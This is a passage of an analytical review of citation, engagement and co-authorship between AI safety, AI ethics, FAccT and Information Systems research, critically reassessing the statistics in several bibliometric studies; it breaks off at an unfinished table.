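Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a refusal to deal with the other side, but in their data it means low scores on both scales, which authors can get without refusing anything. For example, one FAccT paper tests whether a ranking of a limited pool of candidates could have come from a fair selection process, a topic that gives no particular reason to bring up loss of control. On the safety side, the 2011 robot paper appeared seven years before the first FAccT conference. Another safety paper uses the word "alignment", but it refers to whether the adjustments a model makes during training point in the same direction.

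Many safety papers also have little to do with effects on people. *Whose Safety?* found that only 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. A paper on the internal workings of a model may therefore omit FAccT research because its subject is different, not because safety researchers refuse to engage with it. It is still fair to ask whether they should study those harms.

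Some disengaged papers share a subject with the other field. One author used titles and abstracts to label every paper with topics from two lists, one made for each field. Of the topics assigned to disengaged ethics papers, 17 percent came from the safety list, and 28 percent of those assigned to disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list. Shared subjects include interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, a lack of suitable governance and models that fail when their data change. Papers on these subjects would have been a fairer test. It would be worrying if nearly all of them ignored the other field, but the study doesn't report how many do.

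Papers in the rarer modes have a higher share of topics from the other field's list, at 30 to 39 percent for ethics papers and 56 to 61 percent for safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that covering the other field's topics is associated with engagement, not integration. Their numbers don't really support this, because coexistence papers, which by definition score low on engagement, have about the same share of the other field's topics as confrontational papers. A simpler reading is that authors who give the other field any serious attention also cover more of its topics.

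The language of the two fields is also becoming more similar. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by turning each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and comparing the embeddings year by year. The similarity rose mostly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. Safety researchers may be taking up ethical subjects, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may also be making all scientific prose more alike. In either case, papers can become more similar without their authors reading each other's work.

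The 95.4 percent figure also lacks a baseline from another pair of fields. Most papers in any technical field address a narrow problem and don't discuss a neighbouring field as a whole, so asking the same questions about papers on computer vision and language processing might well give a figure above 95 percent.

The name and description of compartmentalized coexistence suggest that authors keep the two fields' concerns separate, but a paper must score high on integration to be placed in this mode. One technical paper in the mode combines fairness, robustness and causality in a single measure and treats the ethical concerns only as motivation. Under the model's instructions, combining a fairness measure with a robustness technique is not enough for a high integration score, so another judge could reasonably have called this paper disengaged. If many of the 72 coexistence papers are like it,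 the count of papers that connect the fields is too high. The 91 papers with high engagement are unaffected.

### How far to trust the model's scores

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, 172 from the three rarer modes (the final count is 163) and 100 disengaged ones. They measured agreement between the human and the model with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. At first, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which are moderate and only fair by a common rule of thumb. After they read the model's reasons and reconsidered, kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62.

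The higher figures could mean that the model detected something the human missed, which is quite possible in a long paper, or that the human deferred to the model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people who labelled conversations by theme. When the labellers worked alone, their majority verdicts matched 40 percent of a language model's suggested labels. When other labellers saw the suggestions first, their majority verdicts matched 81 to 87 percent. The model's measured accuracy also rose from 0.47 to 0.79, with a maximum of 1, although its labels had not changed.

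Those labellers were crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists might behave differently. A small experiment suggests that seeing a model's labels influences specialists too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interview transcripts. The experts' choices matched 44 percent of the model's assignments when they worked without help, and 71 percent when they could see those assignments.

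Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a better procedure than the assisted condition in either experiment, because the human scored the papers before seeing the model's reasons. The first figures are therefore the more reliable measure of independent agreement, and the later ones are best read as an upper limit.

The low agreement on integration matters most for the contrast between the two sides. The engagement score determines whether a paper counts as discussing the other field, and the integration score determines whether that discussion counts as confrontation or bridging. The finding that ethics papers are more hostile therefore depends partly on a less reliable scale than the finding that few papers discuss the other field. Random mistakes are unlikely to have produced such a large difference (26 of 47 papers against 6 of 44), but a consistent bias in how the model classifies criticism from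 one side could have.

The check of disengaged papers is also fairly weak, because a sample of 100 from a group of 3,392 can't rule out a small error rate. If the model had wrongly called 3 percent of the group disengaged, a random sample of 100 would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing no mistakes. Correcting those errors would add about 100 papers to the three rarer modes and raise their share from 4.6 to about 7.5 percent. That would be a large relative increase, but more than nine papers in ten would still be disengaged.

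### What this says about citation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures of 25 and 40 percent come from the model's yes-or-no answers about whether each paper refers to the other field or its literature, not from a count of references. A paper gets a "yes" whether it has one relevant citation among eighty, has forty, or names the AI safety community without citing anyone. The agreement figures are for the two scales, so they don't measure the accuracy of these answers.

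Frequent mention is also compatible with very little citation. Suppose that every safety paper had 50 references, and that each reference had a 1 percent chance of being to an ethics paper. The probability that a paper cites no ethics paper at all would be

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6

If each reference in a safety paper had a 1 percent chance of being to ethics research, about 40 percent of safety papers would cite ethics research at least once, which matches the observed rate. For ethics papers, a chance of about 0.6 percent per reference would produce the observed 25 percent. The true shares of references could be higher than this calculation suggests, because a paper that cites one work on a subject tends to cite several.

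Even 1 percent might not be especially low. The rate expected by chance among the papers in *Whose Safety?* is 2.5 percent, so 1 percent would give a ratio of 0.4. That ratio is very rough, since safety authors also cite work from outside those conferences, but it is well above the ratios of 0.06 and 0.11 between language processing and computer vision.

The claim that AI safety and AI ethics papers barely cite one another is unproven and, taken literally, probably too strong. About a third of the papers at least mention the other field. There is much better evidence that the two fields rarely discuss each other's work. Only 91 of 3,555 papers do so, and even if the model missed another 91, the share would be only about 5 percent.

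The study's labelled dataset is public, so another team could add its papers' reference lists and count the citations that accompany those mentions.

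## Who writes papers with whom

Safety and ethics researchers write papers together much less often than chance would predict, but the gap is smaller than the best-known figures suggest. Those figures come from a study by Roytburg and Miller, released as a preprint in December 2025 and published in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) in July 2026. Other researchers already rely on it. *Whose Safety?*, for example, cites it to show which groups are separated, then studies what each group's papers contain.

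### How Roytburg and Miller built the network

The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and security. Keyword lists cut this to about 11,800 papers, and a language model then cut it to 6,442. The second step was needed because the keywords let in a lot of irrelevant work. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list had a false-positive rate of 41 percent and the ethics list 56 percent. In a sample of 120 decisions, the language model agreed with one human checker 91 percent of the time and with another 94 percent.

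Each paper's label still depended on keywords, and the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation". A fairness paper that mentions validating its results could therefore count as mixed.

"Ethics" here also covers much more than FAccT papers. The collection has 2,959 purely ethics papers, but FAccT and AIES supplied only 1,349 papers, so more than half of the purely ethics papers came from elsewhere. A language-processing paper on gender stereotypes counts as ethics research even if its authors have never been to FAccT.

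In the main network, a tie joins two people who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564. An author is "pure" if all their papers are purely safety or all are purely ethics. One mixed paper, or one paper of each kind, makes an author "mixed". There are 1,233 pure safety authors, 1,003 pure ethics authors and 2,328 mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the total.

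About half of the authors with more than one paper are mixed, meaning their work doesn't all fit on one side, which is a lot for two supposedly separate communities. Authors do specialise, though. If everyone had exactly two papers, picked at random from the collection, 59 percent would be mixed, and the share would be higher if people had more papers.

### Four ties in five stay on one side

Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics.

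The overall figure is higher than both group figures because each tie between the groups counts once in the overall figure but counts in both groups' figures. Suppose five safety researchers have all written papers with each other, which makes ten ties, and five ethics researchers have done the same. Four more ties connect the two groups. Overall, 20 of the 24 ties, or 83 percent, are within a group. But each group takes part in 14 ties, of which only ten, or 71 percent, are between its own members.

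The real percentages fit this arithmetic. Working backwards from them gives about 47 percent of ties between two safety authors, 36 percent between two ethics authors and 17 percent between the groups. The same calculation fits the figures Roytburg and Miller give after removing 100, 200, 300 and 400 authors. The calculation has no separate category for ties to mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one group, presumably the one that author's keywords lean towards.

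Every cross-group tie must involve at least one mixed author, because a paper written together by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would make at least one of them mixed. The 83 percent is better described as the share of ties that join people who lean the same way. Roytburg and Miller can't be right to describe it as collaboration between people "exclusively focused" on one field.

Roytburg and Miller compared the 83 percent of ties that fall within a group with two null models, which are randomised versions of the data that show what chance alone would give. One keeps the network as it is and shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of ties but changes whom they are tied to. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either null model, but they don't report how high it was in the randomised networks. With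 two groups of roughly equal size, about 49 percent of ties would cross between groups by chance. The actual share is 17 percent, about a third of that.

Even this comparison probably exaggerates the separation, because the ties and the labels come from the same papers. Suppose every author has three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and takes the label of the majority. Two co-authors share one of those papers. Each of them then has a three-in-four chance of getting that paper's label, so the probability that their labels match is

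(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625

Homophily would be 62.5 percent even if nobody had a preference about whom to work with. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this effect from the null model but not from the real data. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels from them. Against a baseline of 62.5 percent, cross-group ties would be a little under half as common as expected, rather than a third as common. Teams that write several papers together would raise the baseline further.

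Papers with many authors could also distort the figure. Each paper creates a tie between every pair of its authors, so a paper with twenty authors creates 190 ties. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (Martin, Ball and colleagues, 2013) examined more than a century of physics papers and found that fewer than 1 percent had over fifty authors. Leaving those papers out cut the average number of collaborators per author from 59 to 17. AI papers rarely have that many authors, but a few papers with long author lists from big laboratories could still add many ties among safety researchers.

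Employers may matter too. Across AI, university and company researchers write together much less often than they would if co-authors were paired at random. If safety authors are more likely to work for companies, some of the apparent split between subjects comes from where researchers work.

Roytburg and Miller also built a second network, which links two papers if they share an author. Homophily was lower there, at 71.2 percent overall and 61.6 percent for ethics papers. For safety papers it was only 46.5 percent, so more than half of their links led to ethics papers, and it is hard to describe them as sealed off. Roytburg and Miller attribute this mixing to a small number of people who publish on both sides, which is plausible because one author with twenty papers creates 190 links.

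### How many steps apart they are

Two people who have never written a paper together but share a co-author are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller calculated the share of author pairs within a given number of steps of each other.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

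They emphasise that only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0 percent of ethics–ethics pairs are that close, so an ethics researcher is more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. This is probably because safety authors are densely connected, while ethics authors are scattered across many small groups. At seven steps, safety–ethics pairs are not significantly harder to connect than the average pair within a group.

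The 21.5 percent benchmark is puzzling because shuffling labels should give roughly the average for all pairs, which is about 18 percent if the two groups are similar in size. The higher figure would make sense if the shuffle also included well-connected authors from neither group, but then part of the shortfall would have nothing to do with the divide.

Paths of five steps probably don't mean much socially, since they run through four other people. In *A small world of citations?*, a study of eight academic specialties, Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2011) stopped at two steps because they saw no real social connection beyond that. The three-step figures are therefore the most useful in the table, and they show a divide. Only 1.8 percent of safety–ethics pairs are within three steps of each other, compared with 2.3 percent of ethics pairs and 4.1 percent of safety pairs.

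### The brokers

A broker connects people who would otherwise be further apart. To measure how much the two communities depend on brokers, Roytburg and Miller counted how many of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors ran through the best-connected authors. They then removed authors, starting with those who had the most co-authors, and counted again.

| Paths running through | Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
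|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| | 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5% of authors | 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| | 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| | 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, are on 58.0 percent of the paths. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 52.9 percent. These people have so many co-authors that they would be on more than half of the shortest paths between almost any two groups of authors picked at random. The divide between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points for them, and less than two for the top 5 percent of authors.

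The difference from the rewired network is larger, about 20 points for the top 1 percent. Rewiring breaks up every kind of cluster, including laboratories, universities and research topics, so this comparison shows that AI researchers, like most scientists, work in clusters, but not that the safety and ethics clusters account for the difference.

The best-known result is the fall to zero after Roytburg and Miller removed 100 authors. But 81.8 percent of the paths still ran through the top 5 percent after those removals, so many paths remained. The table therefore doesn't support bradleclerc's conclusion from this result, in *Closing the Gap*, that the two communities are "completely disconnected" without the top 1 percent. Even after 400 authors were removed, about 9 percent of the remaining ties crossed between safety and ethics.

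The zero probably appears because Roytburg and Miller had by that point removed all of the roughly 46 people in the top 1 percent, so no path could run through them. The same thing happened in both null models.

For the top 5 percent, connectivity fell more slowly in the real network than in the null models. Their share of paths fell by 37 points after 200 removals, compared with 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity fell much faster in the real network, which encourages a more dramatic reading than these figures support.

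In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller also mistakenly attribute more than 85 percent of bridging connections to 5 percent of *papers*. The figure in their results is for 5 percent of *authors*, or about 228 people. Anyone hoping to support the people who connect the two fields should look for prolific authors rather than a special set of interdisciplinary papers.

A broker can be on the path between two groups without introducing them to each other. Martin and colleagues looked at pairs of physicists who shared a co-author but had never written together. Only about 3.5 percent of these pairs later did, although the chance rose sharply with the number of co-authors they shared. If AI researchers behave similarly, one well-connected person between safety and ethics will lead to very few new collaborations, while several people who connect the same two teams might lead to considerably more.

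### Ties within AI safety

In a smaller project from 2026, a group of doctoral students in social science mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. They chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and checking their choices against reading lists and a textbook. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

More than 95 percent of the authors belonged to a single connected network. University and company researchers formed distinct clusters, linked by people who had belonged to more than one institution. These people made up fewer than 10 percent of the authors but more than 60 percent of the top quarter of brokers, the authors who connect otherwise separate groups. Most of them had moved between universities and industry in mid-career.

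The big AI companies were less central than the students expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities had more of the important connections. Across the whole network, institutions showed almost no tendency to collaborate with others of the same type. The students compare AI safety to a trading zone, where different types of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

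The main brokers within AI safety seem to be people who change employers, whereas the brokers in Roytburg and Miller's study connect subjects. The same people might do both, but neither project tested this. The 200-paper map also can't show how isolated AI safety is from ethics, because it has no ethics community for comparison.

The way the students chose the papers also makes the field look more united than it probably is. Famous papers tend to have many authors, and the ones in this collection averaged at least nine each, so a few shared authors can connect large groups. One commenter pointed out that the MATS fellowship programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection. The students also acknowledged that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. They plan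 to repeat the analysis with a larger collection.

### From co-authors to citations

Researchers cite far more people than they write with. In the physics data, 75 to 80 percent of citations went to papers by people other than the citing authors and their earlier co-authors. About 20 percent were self-citations, and the small remainder went to co-authors' other work. These shares stayed roughly constant for a century. If AI researchers cite the same way, safety and ethics authors could have no co-authors in common and still cite each other heavily.

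Wallace and colleagues also point out that research groups with no co-authors in common may work on identical topics and cite each other. They found almost no citations to recent co-authors in history, sociology and economics, mainly because researchers in those fields had so few. In AI ethics, a philosopher who always writes alone has no ties in a co-authorship network, however much alignment research she reads and cites.

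Still, researchers cite their co-authors more often than chance would predict. Between 1986 and 1995, biochemists cited recent co-authors 155 times as often as they would have by choosing papers at random, and sociologists did so 35 times as often. For co-authors of co-authors, the figures were 16 for biochemists and 3 for sociologists. Most of the effect disappears one step beyond direct co-authors, which is another reason not to read much into paths of five or seven.

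Co-authors also return citations more often. When one physicist cited another, the second later cited the first in 43.8 percent of cases if they had written together and 13.5 percent if they had not. Citations to co-authors' work also came sooner, after an average of 6.9 years instead of 9.0. But Martin and colleagues warn that co-authors usually work on similar subjects, so they might have cited each other anyway. Working together could make safety and ethics researchers cite each other more, but shared interests could equally explain both the collaboration and the citations.

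The 83 percent homophily figure measures co-authorship, so it doesn't mean that 83 percent of citations stay within one community. A co-authorship network also doesn't show why ties between the communities are missing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the question of whether the two can be brought together to sociologists and anthropologists, who can ask researchers why they do or don't work with each other.

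None of this work on safety and ethics covers Information Systems. Roytburg and Miller's twelve conferences include none from that field, so their network doesn't show whether Information Systems researchers write papers with FAccT or alignment authors.

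## What Information Systems and FAccT papers cite, and who cites them

Most of the evidence about Information Systems comes from its own researchers, who have been counting citations for decades. They cite work from many fields, including AI ethics and FAccT, but other fields seem to cite them rather less. Alignment research barely appears in any of these counts.

### Twelve foundations, none from Information Systems

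Mirbabaie, Brendel and Hofeditz (2022), in *Ethics and AI in Information Systems Research*, tried to find the works on which the debate about AI ethics rests. No obvious classics stood out, so they worked backwards from reference lists. Hofeditz's dissertation, *Towards Hybrid Moral Responsibility by Allocating Human Tasks to Virtual Agents* (2024), contains the full paper, including the steps they took:

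1. In mid-2020 they searched for papers that mentioned both AI and ethics. They used the Information Systems association's own library and Scopus, a general database, where a tool helped them pick out Information Systems journals and related ones. They found 381 papers, or 175 without duplicates.
2. Two people screened the abstracts and keywords and kept the 125 papers that added something to the debate. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.91.
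3. They listed all 5,077 references in those papers and counted how many of the 125 cited each work.
4. They divided each count by the work's age, because they wanted the foundations of the current debate and older works had had longer to collect citations.
5. They plotted the scores and called every work that scored above 1 "fundamental", since those works stood out on the graph.

The score was therefore

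score = citations from the 125 papers ÷ (2020 − year of first version + 1)

The European Commission expert group's 2019 guidelines had eight citations and the highest score, 8 ÷ 2 = 4. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think had the most citations, 14, but scored only 14 ÷ 71 = 0.2 and dropped out.

Twelve works passed. Mirbabaie and colleagues did not sort them into the four communities, but most are easy to place by subject and outlet.

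| Work | Citations | Community or field |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, European Commission expert group (2019) | 8 | AI ethics (guidelines) |
| Framework for a good AI society, Floridi and colleagues (2018) | 8 | AI ethics (philosophy) |
| *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil (2016) | 12 | Popular book, closest to FAccT |
| Report on AI in the UK, House of Lords (2018) | 7 | AI ethics (guidelines) |
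| Study of the ACM's code of ethics, McNamara and colleagues (2018) | 5 | Software engineering |
| Review of ways to research algorithms, Kitchin (2017) | 6 | Social science |
| Study of military dilemmas, Malle and colleagues (2019) | 3 | Robotics |
| Review of AI in healthcare, Yu and colleagues (2018) | 3 | Medicine |
| *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) | 3 | AI ethics (guidelines) |
| Case study of AI ethics in five organisations, Vakkuri and colleagues (2019) | 3 | AI ethics (practice) |
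| Review of tools for applying AI ethics, Morley and colleagues (2020) | 3 | AI ethics (practice) |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, presented by Shahriari and Shahriari (2017) | 8 | AI ethics (guidelines) |

Seven of the twelve come from AI ethics and five from outside the four communities. None comes from an Information Systems journal or conference, FAccT or alignment research.

"Fundamental" is too strong a word for some of these works, since five of them had only three citations from the 125 papers. The healthcare review probably shouldn't have passed, because three citations for a work from 2018 give a score of exactly 1. Papers on AI ethics seem to have had few shared foundations in 2020. Of the 2,433 works in the published ranking, 2,105 had a citation from only one of the 125 papers.

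Dividing citations by a work's age also made a big difference. It removed twelve of the nineteen works with at least five citations and let in the five with three each. As no work had more than 14 citations, nothing from before 2008 could score above 1. A set of ethical guidelines for internet communities from 1996, which Mirbabaie and colleagues discuss, would have needed 26 citations. This puts Information Systems at a disadvantage, because much of its writing on computer ethics is older. Mirbabaie and colleagues also report no fundamental Information Systems paper among the most-cited works. But they say that most, though not all, of the highly cited works came from outside the discipline, so the weighting may have removed some that came from inside it.

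The absence of FAccT papers is harder to explain by the formula, because it favours recent work. A FAccT paper from 2018 needed only four citations to pass, and one from 2019 needed three. The conference had met only three times by then, but other works from the same years made the list.

These findings cover only what papers in and around Information Systems cite. Mirbabaie and colleagues think that researchers in other disciplines would find much the same foundations, but they did not test this. A list based on what philosophers or FAccT researchers cite might be quite different. It could include an Information Systems paper, but that seems unlikely, since even the list drawn from the discipline's own library has none.

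Mirbabaie and colleagues also found that most of the new principles for AI had older counterparts in Information Systems work on privacy, nudging and research ethics. The AI ethics works seemed to follow those older principles without citing them. The Information Systems work may have influenced them, but a common source is more likely. Floridi and colleagues took four of their five principles from bioethics, where beneficence and justice were familiar long before anyone applied them to software. The Information Systems paper on nudging, which supplies several of the matching principles, came out in 2018, the same year as the framework by Floridi and colleagues.

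Google Scholar showed no citations for the European guidelines, the House of Lords report or the Beijing principles, so an automated count could easily miss some of the AI ethics works that Information Systems authors cite most.

### Who cited Information Systems journals before FAccT existed

Information Systems researchers have long worried that they take ideas from other fields and give few back. *Is Information Systems a Reference Discipline?* examined this concern using 4,668 citations, made between 1997 and 2000, to 1,120 articles in six journals. Of these citations, 43.9 percent came from Information Systems publications, 28 percent from computer science and 7.6 percent from management. The paper concluded that other disciplines had begun to rely on Information Systems.

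That conclusion depends heavily on one of the six journals, *Communications of the ACM*, which is a magazine for all of computing. It received 57.2 percent of the citations, and only 27.3 percent of those came from Information Systems. Without it, the share of citations from Information Systems rises from 44 to about 66 percent.

Agarwal (2016), in *On the Intellectual Structure and Evolution of ISR*, studied one leading journal, *Information Systems Research*, between 2012 and 2015. More than 75 percent of the citations it received came from other Information Systems journals, but only about 37.5 percent of the citations it made went to them. Agarwal tentatively concluded that the field draws on many disciplines and contributes less to them.

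The 75 percent figure is probably a little high. Agarwal left out every source with fewer than 25 citations over the four years, which removed about a quarter of the citations received. Many of those presumably came from distant fields, but even if all of them did, 55 percent of all citations received would still have come from inside the discipline. Agarwal also counted some software and education journals as Information Systems, and acknowledged that others might classify journals differently.

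The imbalance is in who cites the journal. Its papers don't seem to cite their own field unusually often, since Wahle and colleagues found a similar rate in language processing.

These counts cover periods before the first FAccT conference and include all of Information Systems, most of which had nothing to do with AI or harm. Most other fields already overlooked the discipline, so it is plausible that FAccT and alignment researchers would too, but the counts can't show whether they did.

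### What reviews inside the discipline draw on

More recent reviews by Information Systems researchers do deal with harms, and how much they use FAccT papers depends a lot on where the reviewers searched for papers.

For *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) screened the titles of 9,392 papers published between 2017 and 2020 at FAccT and three large machine-learning and data-mining conferences, and kept 166 about fairness. They then searched leading outlets in all disciplines and added 114 more. Their abstract gives a total of 310 articles, but the appendix describes 280.

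FAccT supplied 47 of the 280 papers, or one in six. Dolata and colleagues sorted every paper by whether it treated fairness mainly as a technical matter, such as a formula that an algorithm must satisfy, or as a social one. They classed 13 of the 47 FAccT papers as social, compared with 5 of the 119 from the other three conferences. For Information Systems readers of this review, FAccT is therefore the main conference source of social thinking about fairness.

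Dolata and colleagues drew out the assumptions behind the technical and social approaches in these papers, argued against both, and proposed that researchers study the software and the people around it together. Their discipline calls this a sociotechnical perspective, and they said that no paper in the sample fully adopted it. They classed one of the FAccT papers, "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", as social. Its authors might well disagree, but this kind of argument is much closer to engagement than most of the passing mentions between safety and ethics papers.

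One paper in six is not a reliable estimate of the normal citation rate, because the reviewers chose FAccT as a place to look and so were bound to find FAccT papers. They did not screen AIES. Alignment papers were unlikely to be included because the search terms were words such as "fair", "bias" and "discriminate". None of the listed titles appears to be about alignment. Information Systems journals provided only a handful of articles, one of them by the same three authors.

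Bartsch, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Present and Future of Accountability for AI Systems*, come closer to counting references. They collected 5,809 publications from the Web of Science database, 684 of them in its Information Systems category, and calculated how each discipline's references were spread across the others.

| Discipline | Share of Information Systems references that go to it | Share of its own references that go to Information Systems |
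|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 25% | 7% |
| Medicine | 17% | 3% |
| Engineering | 13% | 3% |
| Natural science | 11% | 2% |
| Information Systems | 9% | 9% |
| Business | 6% | 4% |
| Social sciences | 5% | 4% |
| Ethics | 1% | 5% |

Bartsch and colleagues conclude that Information Systems depends on other disciplines for its ideas about accountability and has little influence on them. The figures for ethics don't fit this conclusion, since ethics papers give Information Systems a larger share of their references than Information Systems papers give ethics. This doesn't show that Information Systems authors neglect ethics in particular. Computer scientists also give ethics 1 percent of their references, and medical researchers give it less, probably because the category is small.

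This table probably does not describe the business-school discipline, because Bartsch and colleagues used the same broad category as Shukla and colleagues, "Computer Science, Information Systems", which includes a lot of general computing. The low rate of self-citation also suggests this problem. The category contains about 12 percent of the publications, but only 9 percent of its references go to work in the same category, whereas members of a research community normally cite each other more than chance would predict. The comparison is rough, because the references also go to works outside the collection. Agarwal's figure for one of the discipline's central journals was four times as high.

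The collection may also contain many papers unrelated to accountability. The search included every word that starts with "responsive", which in medicine often describes how a patient reacts to treatment. The most common terms in the publications from other disciplines include "tumor", "gene" and "breast cancer". These terms seem more likely to come from papers that use machine learning to predict how patients will respond to a drug than from papers about accountability. Such papers would also help explain why 17 percent of the Information Systems references go to medicine. Bartsch and colleagues, however, take the terms as a sign that accountability matters in medicine, and they judged a random sample of 300 publications to be relevant.

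They also compared which words appear in similar contexts to "accountability". These words were about improving systems and protecting people in the Information Systems papers, and about regulation and risk in the other papers. They interpret this as a sign that the Information Systems papers treat accountability as a virtue, while the others treat it as a means of control. If that is right, authors on the two sides could cite each other and still mean different things by "accountability". But words like "accuracy" and "performance" are weak evidence that a paper treats accountability as a virtue.

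The table has no separate row for FAccT or alignment research, but the paper's argument does draw on FAccT. Bartsch and colleagues take their definition of algorithmic accountability from a literature review that Maranke Wieringa presented at the conference in 2020, and say that Information Systems researchers usually see accountability this way. A single reference like that may matter more to a paper than a dozen in its introduction, but a table of percentages doesn't show the difference.

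In *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research*, Benbya, Strich and Trieu (2025) searched only the premier journals of their own discipline. They looked for phrases such as "unintended consequences" and "unexpected outcomes" in titles and abstracts up to November 2024. Of the 72 papers they found, only 15 were mainly about unintended consequences, and four of those were about algorithmic systems. One of the four examined "Robodebt", an Australian government programme that automated the collection of welfare debts and caused severe distress. Another found that labelling news stories as recommended by AI made readers believe true stories less but did not change their belief in false ones.

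Benbya and colleagues complain that researchers in their field usually study unintended consequences only after the damage has appeared, and rarely say for whom they were unintended. FAccT and alignment researchers have both written a good deal about foreseeing harm, but a search limited to Information Systems journals could not find any of that work. The 51 references in *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research* include work by sociologists from Robert Merton to Michel Callon, but no FAccT or alignment papers.

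A review of one discipline can reasonably search that discipline's journals, but this affects what its readers find. An Information Systems reader who starts with Dolata and colleagues will find dozens of FAccT papers, while one who starts with Benbya and colleagues will find none, and neither will learn much about alignment.

### What FAccT papers cite

For FAccT, the most direct evidence is the citation network that Laufer and colleagues built from the conference's first four years. It contains the FAccT papers and every paper that they cite or that cites them. Laufer and colleagues used the Louvain method, a standard algorithm, to divide the network into clusters of papers that have more citation links with each other than with the rest, then read the titles in each cluster to identify its subject.

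This method works well for finding the research areas around FAccT, but not for finding what FAccT authors ignore. A paper enters the network only if it cites a FAccT paper or is cited by one. If no paper in an Information Systems journal met that condition, the whole discipline would be missing from the graph. The clusters also group papers by who cites whom, so a cluster on explaining decisions could contain papers by computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers.

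Laufer and colleagues found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness took up an outsized share of FAccT research, at the expense of policy and governance. They also concluded that the conference had exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines. The mix of disciplines among the papers fits that conclusion, but it comes from the study's survey, not its citation network. They emailed 918 people and got 60 replies, and people who answer a survey about a conference are probably more attached to it than those who don't. Three-quarters of those who replied had a background in science or engineering, so many of them may well have met unfamiliar ideas at FAccT, but that doesn't mean they went on to cite them.

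*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on fairness and accountability has missed the important literature on human rights. It argues that researchers in this area rarely say which values guide them, and that human rights would provide a set with wide support across cultures. Human rights advocates had already complained that some of these researchers write as if nobody had worked out the relevant ethical norms before. The paper also cites a survey of 146 papers on bias in language processing, few of which considered why a bias was harmful or to whom.

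These criticisms concern a research area wider than FAccT, and the survey was about language processing. FAccT had given human rights some attention, with tutorials on the subject at its 2020 conference. Prabhakaran and colleagues link communities by presenting human rights as an answer to which values an AI system should have. They observe that AI safety researchers have done a lot of work on how to encode human values, and much less on which values to choose.

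None of this evidence shows a clear divide between FAccT and philosophical AI ethics. Some FAccT authors do use philosophy. Dolata and colleagues' sample includes a FAccT paper by Reuben Binns on what political philosophy can teach machine-learning researchers, and another author's paper on measuring justice. But two examples don't show how common this is, and the survey respondent who complained about poor integration with philosophers may have been describing the usual case.

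Information Systems researchers seem to encounter FAccT and AI ethics as separate literatures. Mirbabaie and colleagues started from papers about "ethics" and found philosophers and guidelines but no FAccT papers, while Dolata and colleagues started from "fairness" and found many FAccT papers. Part of this difference comes from their methods, since one team followed references and the other chose its conferences in advance. Still, it is a reason to treat FAccT and AI ethics separately when measuring their links to Information Systems.

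The longer history of AI research may help explain why such links are weak. *The Evolution of Citation Graphs in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces references in AI papers from the 1950s onwards. Early AI researchers drew strongly on philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite computer science and mathematics. Social scientists' references to AI have not kept pace with the number of AI papers. Frank and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' preference for specialised conferences and the growth of corporate research have made the field harder for outsiders to follow.

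That study covers AI research as a whole and appeared when FAccT was only a year old. Li and colleagues have since found that five AI subfields are citing more outside work again. So the long decline is useful background for alignment research, much of which grew out of machine learning, but it is weak evidence about FAccT, whose founders set out to bring in lawyers and social scientists.

### Coverage of each pair

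No one appears to have fully counted the citations in both directions between any two of these communities. The best-measured pair is AI safety and AI ethics, with AI ethics defined broadly enough to include FAccT.

| Pair | Coverage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
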